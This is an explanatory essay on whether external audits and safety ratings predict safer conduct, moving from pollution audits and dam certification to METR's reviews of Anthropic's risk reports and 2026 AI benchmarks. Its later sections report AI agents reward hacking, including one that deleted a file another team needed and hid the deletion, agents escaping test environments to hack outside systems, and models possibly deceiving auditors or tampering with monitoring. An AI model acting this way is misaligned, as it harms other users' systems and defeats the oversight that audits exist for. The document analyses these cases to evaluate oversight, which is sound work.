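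Hospitals have much more experience of surveying the people they serve. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *BMJ Open* and found that patients' reports of better experiences generally went together with safer and more effective care. But satisfaction can be a misleading measure. Fenton and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed about 52,000 American adults and found that the most satisfied quarter were 26% more likely to die during the study than the least satisfied, after adjusting for health and other differences. One possible reason is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need. To assess safety, it is more useful to ask patients whether a nurse checked their name before giving them a drug than whether they liked the nurse.

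AI companies' customers can report a harmful answer from a chatbot, but they can't tell whether a thief could copy the model's weights, and they may give high satisfaction scores to a model that flatters them. The public has a stronger claim to be heard on how much risk a company may take, and SaferAI's criteria give companies credit for consulting it.

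## What do third-party audits add, and when do they fail?

Patients and neighbours see an organisation from the outside, and most employees see only their own part of it. An auditor can ask to see the rest and check whether practice matches written policy, for example by trying the doors in a factory whose fire policy says they must stay unlocked.

Auditors compare kinds of evidence that a document grader never sees together. To check an AI company's rule that a safety committee must approve each release, an auditor could read the committee's minutes, ask two members separately what they discussed, and find out whether the test results reached the committee before the launch. If the company reported that a model failed a test of hacking ability, the auditor could rerun the test.

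Auditors can't check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a hospital keeps thousands of sterilisation records and 10% of them are faulty. An auditor who picks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one faulty record. If only 1% are faulty, the chance falls to 18%. Sampling is therefore better at detecting widespread faults than rare ones. These odds also depend on the auditor picking the records, and if the hospital picks them, a clean sample is little evidence that the rest are sound.

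An audit can also mislead even when all its findings are correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it could happen at an AI company. The auditor might examine the flagship public model but not a less guarded internal one with wider permissions. The company might enable a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. Or it might protect its public service well but leave the stored model weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

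All of this assumes that the auditor wants to find and report problems. The best evidence on whether auditors do comes from audits of chimney emissions in western India.

### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private environmental auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator, which can shut down serious offenders. Under the ordinary system, the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

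Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
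- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant had no say over the money.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The engineers also measured emissions at plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements put the share at 59%. So the auditors passed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or nearly nine in ten.

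The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. About 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Actual emissions vary widely, and there is no reason for them to cluster there. A rater who has only the audit reports can look for the same pattern, and has reason to be suspicious of any scheme in which most organisations pass by a small margin.

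Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules than at the plants that paid them. The false reports therefore didn't come only from a few dishonest or incompetent people whom better selection would have removed.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the cuts came from the plants that polluted most, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

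The researchers introduced the changes largely as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Copying only the random assignment, or only the repeat measurements, may not produce the same result. The reform also had advantages that audits of safety governance usually lack. The auditors measured a number, a second engineer could measure it again, and a regulator was ready to act on it. Auditors who disagree about whether a board takes safety seriously can't settle the question by repeating a physical measurement.

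The conflict of interest in Gujarat's pollution audits also arises in safety certification, where companies commonly choose and pay the certifier.

### Ali Enterprises and Brumadinho

In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, as meeting SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A local firm had inspected the factory on RINA's behalf. The factory burned down on 11 September, about three weeks after it was certified. More than 250 workers died, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors.

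In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Inspectors can't predict arson, but they can notice when people have no way out, and exits are among the easiest things in a factory to check. RINA has rejected responsibility. An owner who knows that an inspector is coming can unlock the doors for the day, so an honest inspector could have found the exits open. The remedy is an unannounced visit and private interviews with workers.

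The dam at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, is a worse case because the assessors' own calculations showed the danger. The mining company Vale used the dam to store waste from an iron ore mine. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, assessed its stability. Engineers measure stability by the factor of safety, which is a structure's strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing, and engineers commonly look for at least 1.3 against the kind of sudden failure that threatened this dam. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 and signed a declaration that the dam was stable.

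On 25 January 2019 the dam collapsed and the mud killed 270 people. Investigators found an email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that the dam would fail the assessment and that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. Brazilian prosecutors say Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy calculated a similar figure and refused to accept it as safe. In 2020 they charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

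If the prosecutors are right, Vale found an auditor who would give a better answer, as the plants in Gujarat could do every year. More access or expertise would not have helped, since the engineers already knew the safety factor. A published rule that no one may sign below 1.3 might have helped, because anyone who read the report could then have seen the breach. A rule requiring a client to tell the regulator why it is replacing an assessor who refused to sign might also have helped.

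These two certificates, like the surveys at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon, can't show how often such documents are wrong. That would require comparing many certified and uncertified organisations.

### Audits that mostly correct the paperwork

An honest auditor with good access can still miss the serious problem by concentrating on small ones. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae report that the corrective actions organisations took after safety audits mostly tidied up documents and administration, and did much less about the hazards that could kill someone. For example, an audit might find an unsigned form, and the organisation might get it signed without checking whether the control it describes works.

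The three researchers argue that such audits reassure managers when the organisation has deeper problems that need fixing. Managers receive a list of faults, fix them all, and reasonably feel that the site is safer. A long list can also look like evidence of a thorough audit. Their companion paper, *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), examines how investigators explain failed audits. Investigators often claim that a better audit would have caught the problem, which is easy to say once everyone knows what went wrong.

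Auditors have understandable reasons to favour documents. They can find a missing signature in a short visit, and the finding is hard to dispute. Judging that the control room has too few people, or that operators don't understand what happens when a vessel gets too cold, takes more time and expertise, and the client is more likely to contest it.

The Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, shows that an audit can confirm that a safety management system exists without establishing whether it works. Assessors from Exxon, which owned the operating company, gave the plant's system a favourable review about six months before an explosion killed two workers in September 1998. A royal commission later found that the operating company had never carried out the detailed hazard study it had planned for the part of the plant that exploded, and had not trained plant workers to recognise the danger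 they faced. The assessors were less independent than a hired certifier, but any auditor who checks only the system on paper can make the same mistake.

The Baker Panel similarly thought BP's own process safety audits at its American refineries concentrated too much on legal compliance and relied too heavily on company staff.

A rater who uses audit results can also read what the auditors asked for. Twenty findings about training records and none about equipment may mean that the equipment is fine, or that nobody with the right knowledge looked at it. The number of findings is therefore a poor scorecard indicator. Using it also puts organisations that hire better auditors at a disadvantage, because better auditors tend to find more problems.

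### How deep an AI audit goes

There are few established audits for AI companies, and people use the word "audit" for anything from a week of testing to months inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell these apart. The table gives their description of each level, with their rough estimates from January 2026 of its cost and when it would be feasible.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible | Cost |
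|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of one system, some internal information, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, test logs, decision records, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
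| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, power to examine any decision, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

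The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. A level 1 auditor accepts most of what the company states and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor could repeat a sample of the company's own tests, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements, and check internal records to see whether the company followed its release procedure. A level 2 audit can expose negligence or cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Only the two higher levels try to deal with active deception.

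Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general, and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. They described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and they think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Their dates for the higher levels are closer to conditional hopes than to forecasts, because they depended on large investments starting soon.

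Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, an extra review when there is a new model or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the parts that change daily. A scorecard that gives a company credit for "an external audit" leaves out this information unless it also records the audit's level and date.

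To keep auditors independent, they propose several safeguards:

- Auditors disclose all their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, observe a waiting period.
- A non-profit body with government backing inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as a similar body does for American accounting firms.

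These requirements get stricter at each level. Level 1 requires standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 also requires auditors to have other sources of revenue and to publish their terms of engagement. Level 3 adds that someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

That order is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Gujarat. The auditors there did much simpler work than a level 1 audit, and a regulator read their results. Even so, while the plants paid them, most of their favourable reports on offenders were false. Deeper access makes it harder for a company to fool its auditor, but doesn't stop the auditor from going along with the company. If level 3 is years away, auditees can keep paying for every audit that is feasible until then. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay, and with so few auditors available, a strict rule against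 auditee payment now might mean fewer audits. Several of them also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they know the practical obstacles well and have a stake in how the market develops.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments several times since 2025. These reviews are the clearest public example of what an outsider with some inside access can add.

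Anthropic published its second regular risk report in August 2026. One section of the *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with access to something important pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, and that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

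In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

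The withheld examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone grading only the public report could not have reached that conclusion.

A yes-or-no rating of this review would record that METR agreed with Anthropic but omit the most important part, which is why the model is considered safe. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor might be safe too, but safety that depends on limited capability becomes less reassuring as models improve.

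The review was also a thin audit. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They did not test the models or interview staff for the review, so in those respects it falls short of level 1, though they saw more of Anthropic's reasoning than many outside testers do. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments, none of which affected the conclusions. Readers can't tell whether the possibility of a veto made the reviewers more careful about their wording, but the published criticism suggests that it didn't silence them.

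METR's earlier reviews differed in how much access the reviewers had and in what they concluded. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal documents and written answers and spoke to staff. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public did not and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its summary of that review, METR (2026) criticised some of Anthropic's reasoning as weak and doubted that its alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR reached its harshest verdict in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, where it concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that the risk of models automating research and development was very low.

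The next review of that subject went much deeper. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR's team analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. In a companion report, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that help from AI was the main reason. Chan and Huamani note that team members disagreed, and that progress on messier tasks may have been slower.

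With months of work, non-public data and staff interviews, this comes close to a level 2 audit, although it covered one kind of risk and not the whole company. The extra access also let METR produce its own estimate in November, whereas in October it could give a view on whether Anthropic's argument was convincing. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and Chan and Huamani report that its redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

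### Who chooses the evaluator

On 15 October 2026, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on the review earlier and did not get this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, so this is not the full access of a level 3 audit.

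Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August report. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which has the widest access and publication rights similar to the second tier's. A scorecard that counts how many outside organisations have examined a company would not show that Anthropic can still veto SecureBio's findings but no longer METR's.

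Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic described the direct payment as temporary and told reporters that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

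On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. Evaluators should not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's fee may meet the last condition, but the second is a problem because Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business in December 2025 to help corporate clients use Claude. An evaluator can worry about upsetting such a large partner even if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds.

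METR is in a better position because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Social ties can affect judgement even when no money is involved, and they are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts. SaferAI, for example, graded a framework that its own staff had helped to write.

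Even METR lacks the protection of random assignment, which the auditors in Gujarat had. Anthropic chose METR, as OpenAI chooses its own evaluators, and a company that picks its reviewer can pick a different one next year. Random assignment would need several qualified organisations, and there may not be enough of them yet. An easier first step would be for companies to announce whenever they end or shorten an evaluator's access, and for the evaluator to be free to say why.

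### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire any. The legislature removed a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030 from the bill before passing it. A developer can therefore comply while reporting very little outside evaluation, as long as its statements about that evaluation aren't materially false.

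New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and like that law, it relies on companies disclosing how they use outside assessors and doesn't require an audit.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The code suggests a public call for applicants lasting 20 business days as one way to search. Companies could end up using the second exception often, because there are few evaluators and the terms a company offers affect who applies.

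The European requirement also focuses mainly on testing models. An evaluator can satisfy it by testing a model for dangerous abilities without reading any board minutes, so a company could comply in full even though no outsider has checked who can stop a release.

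## Do high scores predict safer behaviour?

Even an auditor with full access describes an organisation only as it is during the visit. People who use ratings usually want to know what will happen later, such as whether a plant will catch fire or an AI company's next model will misbehave. Researchers can test a rating's ability to predict such outcomes, called its predictive validity, by comparing what happens after the rating at highly rated and poorly rated organisations.

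### What a fair test needs

To test whether a score predicts safety, the score must be set before the outcomes it is compared with. If a rater lowers a company's score after an accident, the score matches the accident only because it already takes it into account. Raters can make a subtler version of this mistake when they set weights. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that sold governance ratings to investors, weighted about 64 variables by their correlation with companies' risk and past performance. A formula built this way will appear accurate when tested against the same past data.

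The outcome also has to be measured independently of the score. Violation counts are not independent if inspectors visit low-rated factories more often. Researchers also have to allow for exposure, meaning how many chances an organisation had to cause harm. A refinery with 5,000 workers will usually have more injuries than one with 50, so a fair comparison uses injuries per hour worked.

Finally, the test needs enough organisations. Suppose each plant in one group has a 1-in-200 chance of a major fire each year, and each plant in another group has a 1-in-100 chance. Researchers would need about 4,700 plant-years of data on each group, or 470 plants in each for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

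### Governance ratings and company scandals

ISS said there was "no doubt" that its governance ratings could have helped some investors avoid the losses at Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed after accounting scandals. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested the claims of four firms that sold such ratings. It used the ratings as they stood on 31 December 2005, when each firm covered between 1,565 and 6,714 American companies. It then identified 419 accounting restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, and 191 class-action lawsuits by shareholders.

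ISS's rating, the best known of the four, had almost no predictive power. GovernanceMetrics International's rating was the best at predicting restatements, but it helped very little in practice. Of 1,489 companies with that rating, 108 restated their accounts. A statistical model that used only ordinary financial data flagged 98 companies as likely to restate, and 11 of them did. With the rating added, the model flagged 240, and 28 of them did. It caught more restating companies mostly because it flagged many more companies. The share of flagged companies that restated rose only from 11% to 12%, compared with 7% for companies picked at random.

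These figures probably overstate the rating's accuracy, because the researchers built and tested the model on the same companies. However, Daines and colleagues point out that an investor may prefer many false alarms to one missed scandal.

The poor results may be partly due to unstable scores. ISS scored companies on their takeover defences, the rules that make a company hard to buy. Companies rarely change these rules, but the correlation between ISS's 2005 and 2006 scores was only 0.25. For a rival, The Corporate Library, it was 0.94. ISS had probably changed its formula, so a company's score could change even when its defences hadn't, which made the scores a poor basis for forecasts.

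The exception was a rating by Audit Integrity, which looked for warning signs in companies' financial statements instead of comparing their boards with a list of best practices. It predicted lawsuits and later profits better than the other ratings. In the published version of the paper, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) conclude that the commercial rankings do not give shareholders useful information. According to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010), the owner of ISS announced in February 2010 that it was dropping its single governance score. It also stopped giving companies extra credit for sending their directors on ISS courses.

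### Past pollution and good intentions

Environmental ratings have done somewhat better. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) examined the ratings of KLD, a firm whose scores guided billions of dollars of investment. KLD recorded seven possible environmental "strengths", such as recycling or clean energy, and seven "concerns", such as hazardous waste. The paper compared these with official data on 588 American companies from 1991 to 2003, including their toxic emissions, fines and major spills.

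After adjustment for industry and size, a company with one more KLD concern had nearly three times the emissions, 69% higher penalties two years later, and a 16.6% chance of a major spill instead of 14.0%. Much of this was because companies that pollute heavily tend to keep doing so. Adjusting for each company's earlier record as well reduced the extra emissions to 33% and the extra penalties to 50%. KLD's concerns therefore gave investors information that the past figures alone did not.

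The KLD strengths had no large or statistically significant relationship with later pollution, penalties or spills. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, so many investors may have been rewarding companies for cleaning up problems they had caused. Of 52 statistically significant links between individual KLD items and later performance, 18 were the opposite of what the ratings implied. For example, companies with a climate change concern went on to have lower penalties and fewer spills than others in their industry.

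KLD was also better at finding big polluters than companies that polluted heavily for their size. It flagged 81% of the companies in the top 3% for total emissions, but only 53% of those in the top 3% for emissions per dollar of sales. A rater who doesn't adjust for exposure will tend to pick out large organisations instead of careless ones.

The contrast between concerns and strengths matters for AI ratings because most of what they score resembles KLD's strengths. SaferAI, for example, scores promises and does not deduct points for harm. Broader ratings of social responsibility have also been poor predictors. *Imitate or Differentiate?* compared competing raters and found that companies with high and low ratings were equally likely to be involved in later scandals.

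### Accredited hospitals

Most American hospitals pay a private organisation to accredit them, which lets them treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. State agencies inspect the rest instead. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status.

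| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their stay, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Of the differences in deaths and readmissions, only the one in medical readmissions was statistically significant. The researchers had set a stricter threshold than usual because they were making four main comparisons, and the difference in medical deaths narrowly missed it. That result is still weak evidence of a benefit, and four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients would matter a great deal if the difference were real.

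Lam and colleagues compared two kinds of inspection, so their results don't show how hospitals would perform with no inspection at all. State inspectors visit every year without warning, while the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, comes every 18 to 36 months.

Defenders of accreditation objected to the choice of outcomes. In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) argued that researchers should measure what accreditation is designed to improve. The Joint Commission's standards mainly concern processes, and a team consisting mostly of its own staff had linked accreditation to better performance on process measures (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011). The objection is reasonable up to a point, since a kitchen hygiene inspection should not be judged by cancer deaths. But patients have little reason to care about accreditation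 if it improves only the processes that accreditors check.

Other studies have been more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. Some of the positive results came from comparing hospitals that met many of the standards with hospitals that met few, a difference that accreditation status alone does not show.

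### Safety certificates and injuries

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety. Like most such standards, it required procedures, such as a process for identifying hazards, but did not set a maximum number of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces.

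One study found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. To isolate the effect of certification itself, it compared changes in injuries at certified workplaces with changes at similar uncertified ones. It estimated that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%. The certifier BSI puts the number of certified sites at roughly 300 and says the research "conclusively prove[d]" the benefits of such a standard.

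A large Danish study found practically no reduction in severe accidents, relative to uncertified workplaces, after workplaces obtained a safety certificate. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) followed 805 workplaces that obtained a certificate and 12,297 that did not. The first group had 14% fewer severe accidents than the second two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it.

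Both studies may be right. The American result covers all injuries and illnesses, while the main Danish result covers severe accidents, though the Danish researchers found no improvement in reportable accidents overall either. Workplaces may also make their biggest changes while preparing for their first inspection. Dyreborg and colleagues can't tell whether the Danish workplaces were safer two years beforehand because they had always been careful or because they had started preparing.

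Both studies found that certified workplaces were safer on average, so their disagreement hardly matters to a company choosing a supplier. A factory manager who hopes that getting certified will prevent accidents has to decide which study to believe.

### Why some scores predict and others don't

These ratings differ in how directly the thing they score affects the outcome. A procedure for identifying hazards can prevent an injury next week. Having more independent directors on a board might prevent a lawsuit, but only if they ask the right questions, they get honest answers, and the company acts on what they learn. This indirectness may also be why Leapfrog's scores for hospital protocols had no link to infection rates.

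KLD's concerns and strengths suggest that past harm also predicts future harm better than good intentions do, so a rating that records violations starts with an advantage over one that records policies. But a rating based on violations can't identify a company about to have its first serious accident.

Selection can help a rating predict safer behaviour, but only if the more careful organisations choose to take part, as they did with OHSAS 18001. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical companies, so membership was a sign of higher pollution. It isn't obvious which pattern applies to AI companies.

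### The AI Safety Index and models that cheat

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index allows an early test. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 3 June, so the scores could not reflect later events. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests how AI models from many developers behave when they work as agents, carrying out tasks on their own.

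One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Each model faces 25 scenarios of this kind in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Four companies in the index have published rates:

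| Company | AI Safety Index score, July 2026 | Model tested | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google DeepMind, the two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, and their rank correlation is 0.8. But four companies can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those match the index at least this well, so a random order would do so one time in six. Even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

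The result also depends on which Google model represents the company. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind falls behind xAI and the correlation drops to 0.6. The gap between Google's two models is 55 percentage points, larger than the 50 points between the best and worst companies when Gemini 4 Neon represents Google. The index can't explain this gap, because both models came from a company with one safety framework and one set of committees, and the index gives that company a single score.

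Z.ai could be added as a fifth company. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* places it among the developers with double-digit cheating rates, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Z.ai. That puts Z.ai fourth of the five on both lists and raises the correlation to 0.9, or 0.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so someone could make the index look good or bad by choosing which model to include.

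The choice of benchmark gives even more freedom. The index's six domains and the tracker's 17 benchmarks allow 102 comparisons. With four companies, about four of those would match perfectly by chance. Another of the tracker's benchmarks tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on it, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A fair test would name the domain, the benchmark and the models before anyone saw the results.

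Two other tests from 2026 broadly support the index, though neither covers enough companies to be conclusive. The research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get four models to help reliably with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the group ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The costs differed more than a hundredfold.

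The other test comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which looked for cheating in hacking exercises. All the models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Over 475 runs each, three OpenAI models cheated 11.4% to 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%. This puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which agrees with the index but not with Gray Swan. The institute tested older models, so OpenAI may have improved since, or the two tests may measure different behaviours.

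A company's decisions may affect these rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute attributes cheating largely to how developers train their models and "not just raw capability". But a company may train cheating out of a model because customers dislike it, and a rich company can more easily afford to. Money and technical skill could therefore produce both good grades and models that cheat less, even if governance has little effect on either.

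### Incidents during tests

Cheating in a simulation is a stand-in for real harm, but in 2026 some models also entered real computer systems during tests. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, counts three occasions on which a Claude model started hacking outside systems during a test, along with unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government evaluation. Anthropic's September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, lists four such occasions, excluding the British case. It says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

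CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

Taken at face value, these incidents suggest that higher safety scores go with breaking into other people's computers. The companies involved, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, hold the top four places in the index. Four companies drawn at random from the nine would be the top four only once in 126 draws, which researchers would normally count as strong evidence of a link.

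The number of known incidents depends on four things: how many risky tests a company runs, how often its models misbehave in them, how many of those incidents it notices, and how many it discloses. Suppose one company runs 1,000 hacking tests and its models break out in one of every 250. It notices and publishes all four incidents. A second company runs 200 tests and its models break out in one of every 50, so it also has four incidents, but it notices two and publishes one. The second company's models break out five times as often per test, yet its public record looks better because it shows one incident instead of four.

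Leading developers probably also test their models' hacking skills more often, and on models that are better at hacking. A company that never runs such tests can't have an accident during one.

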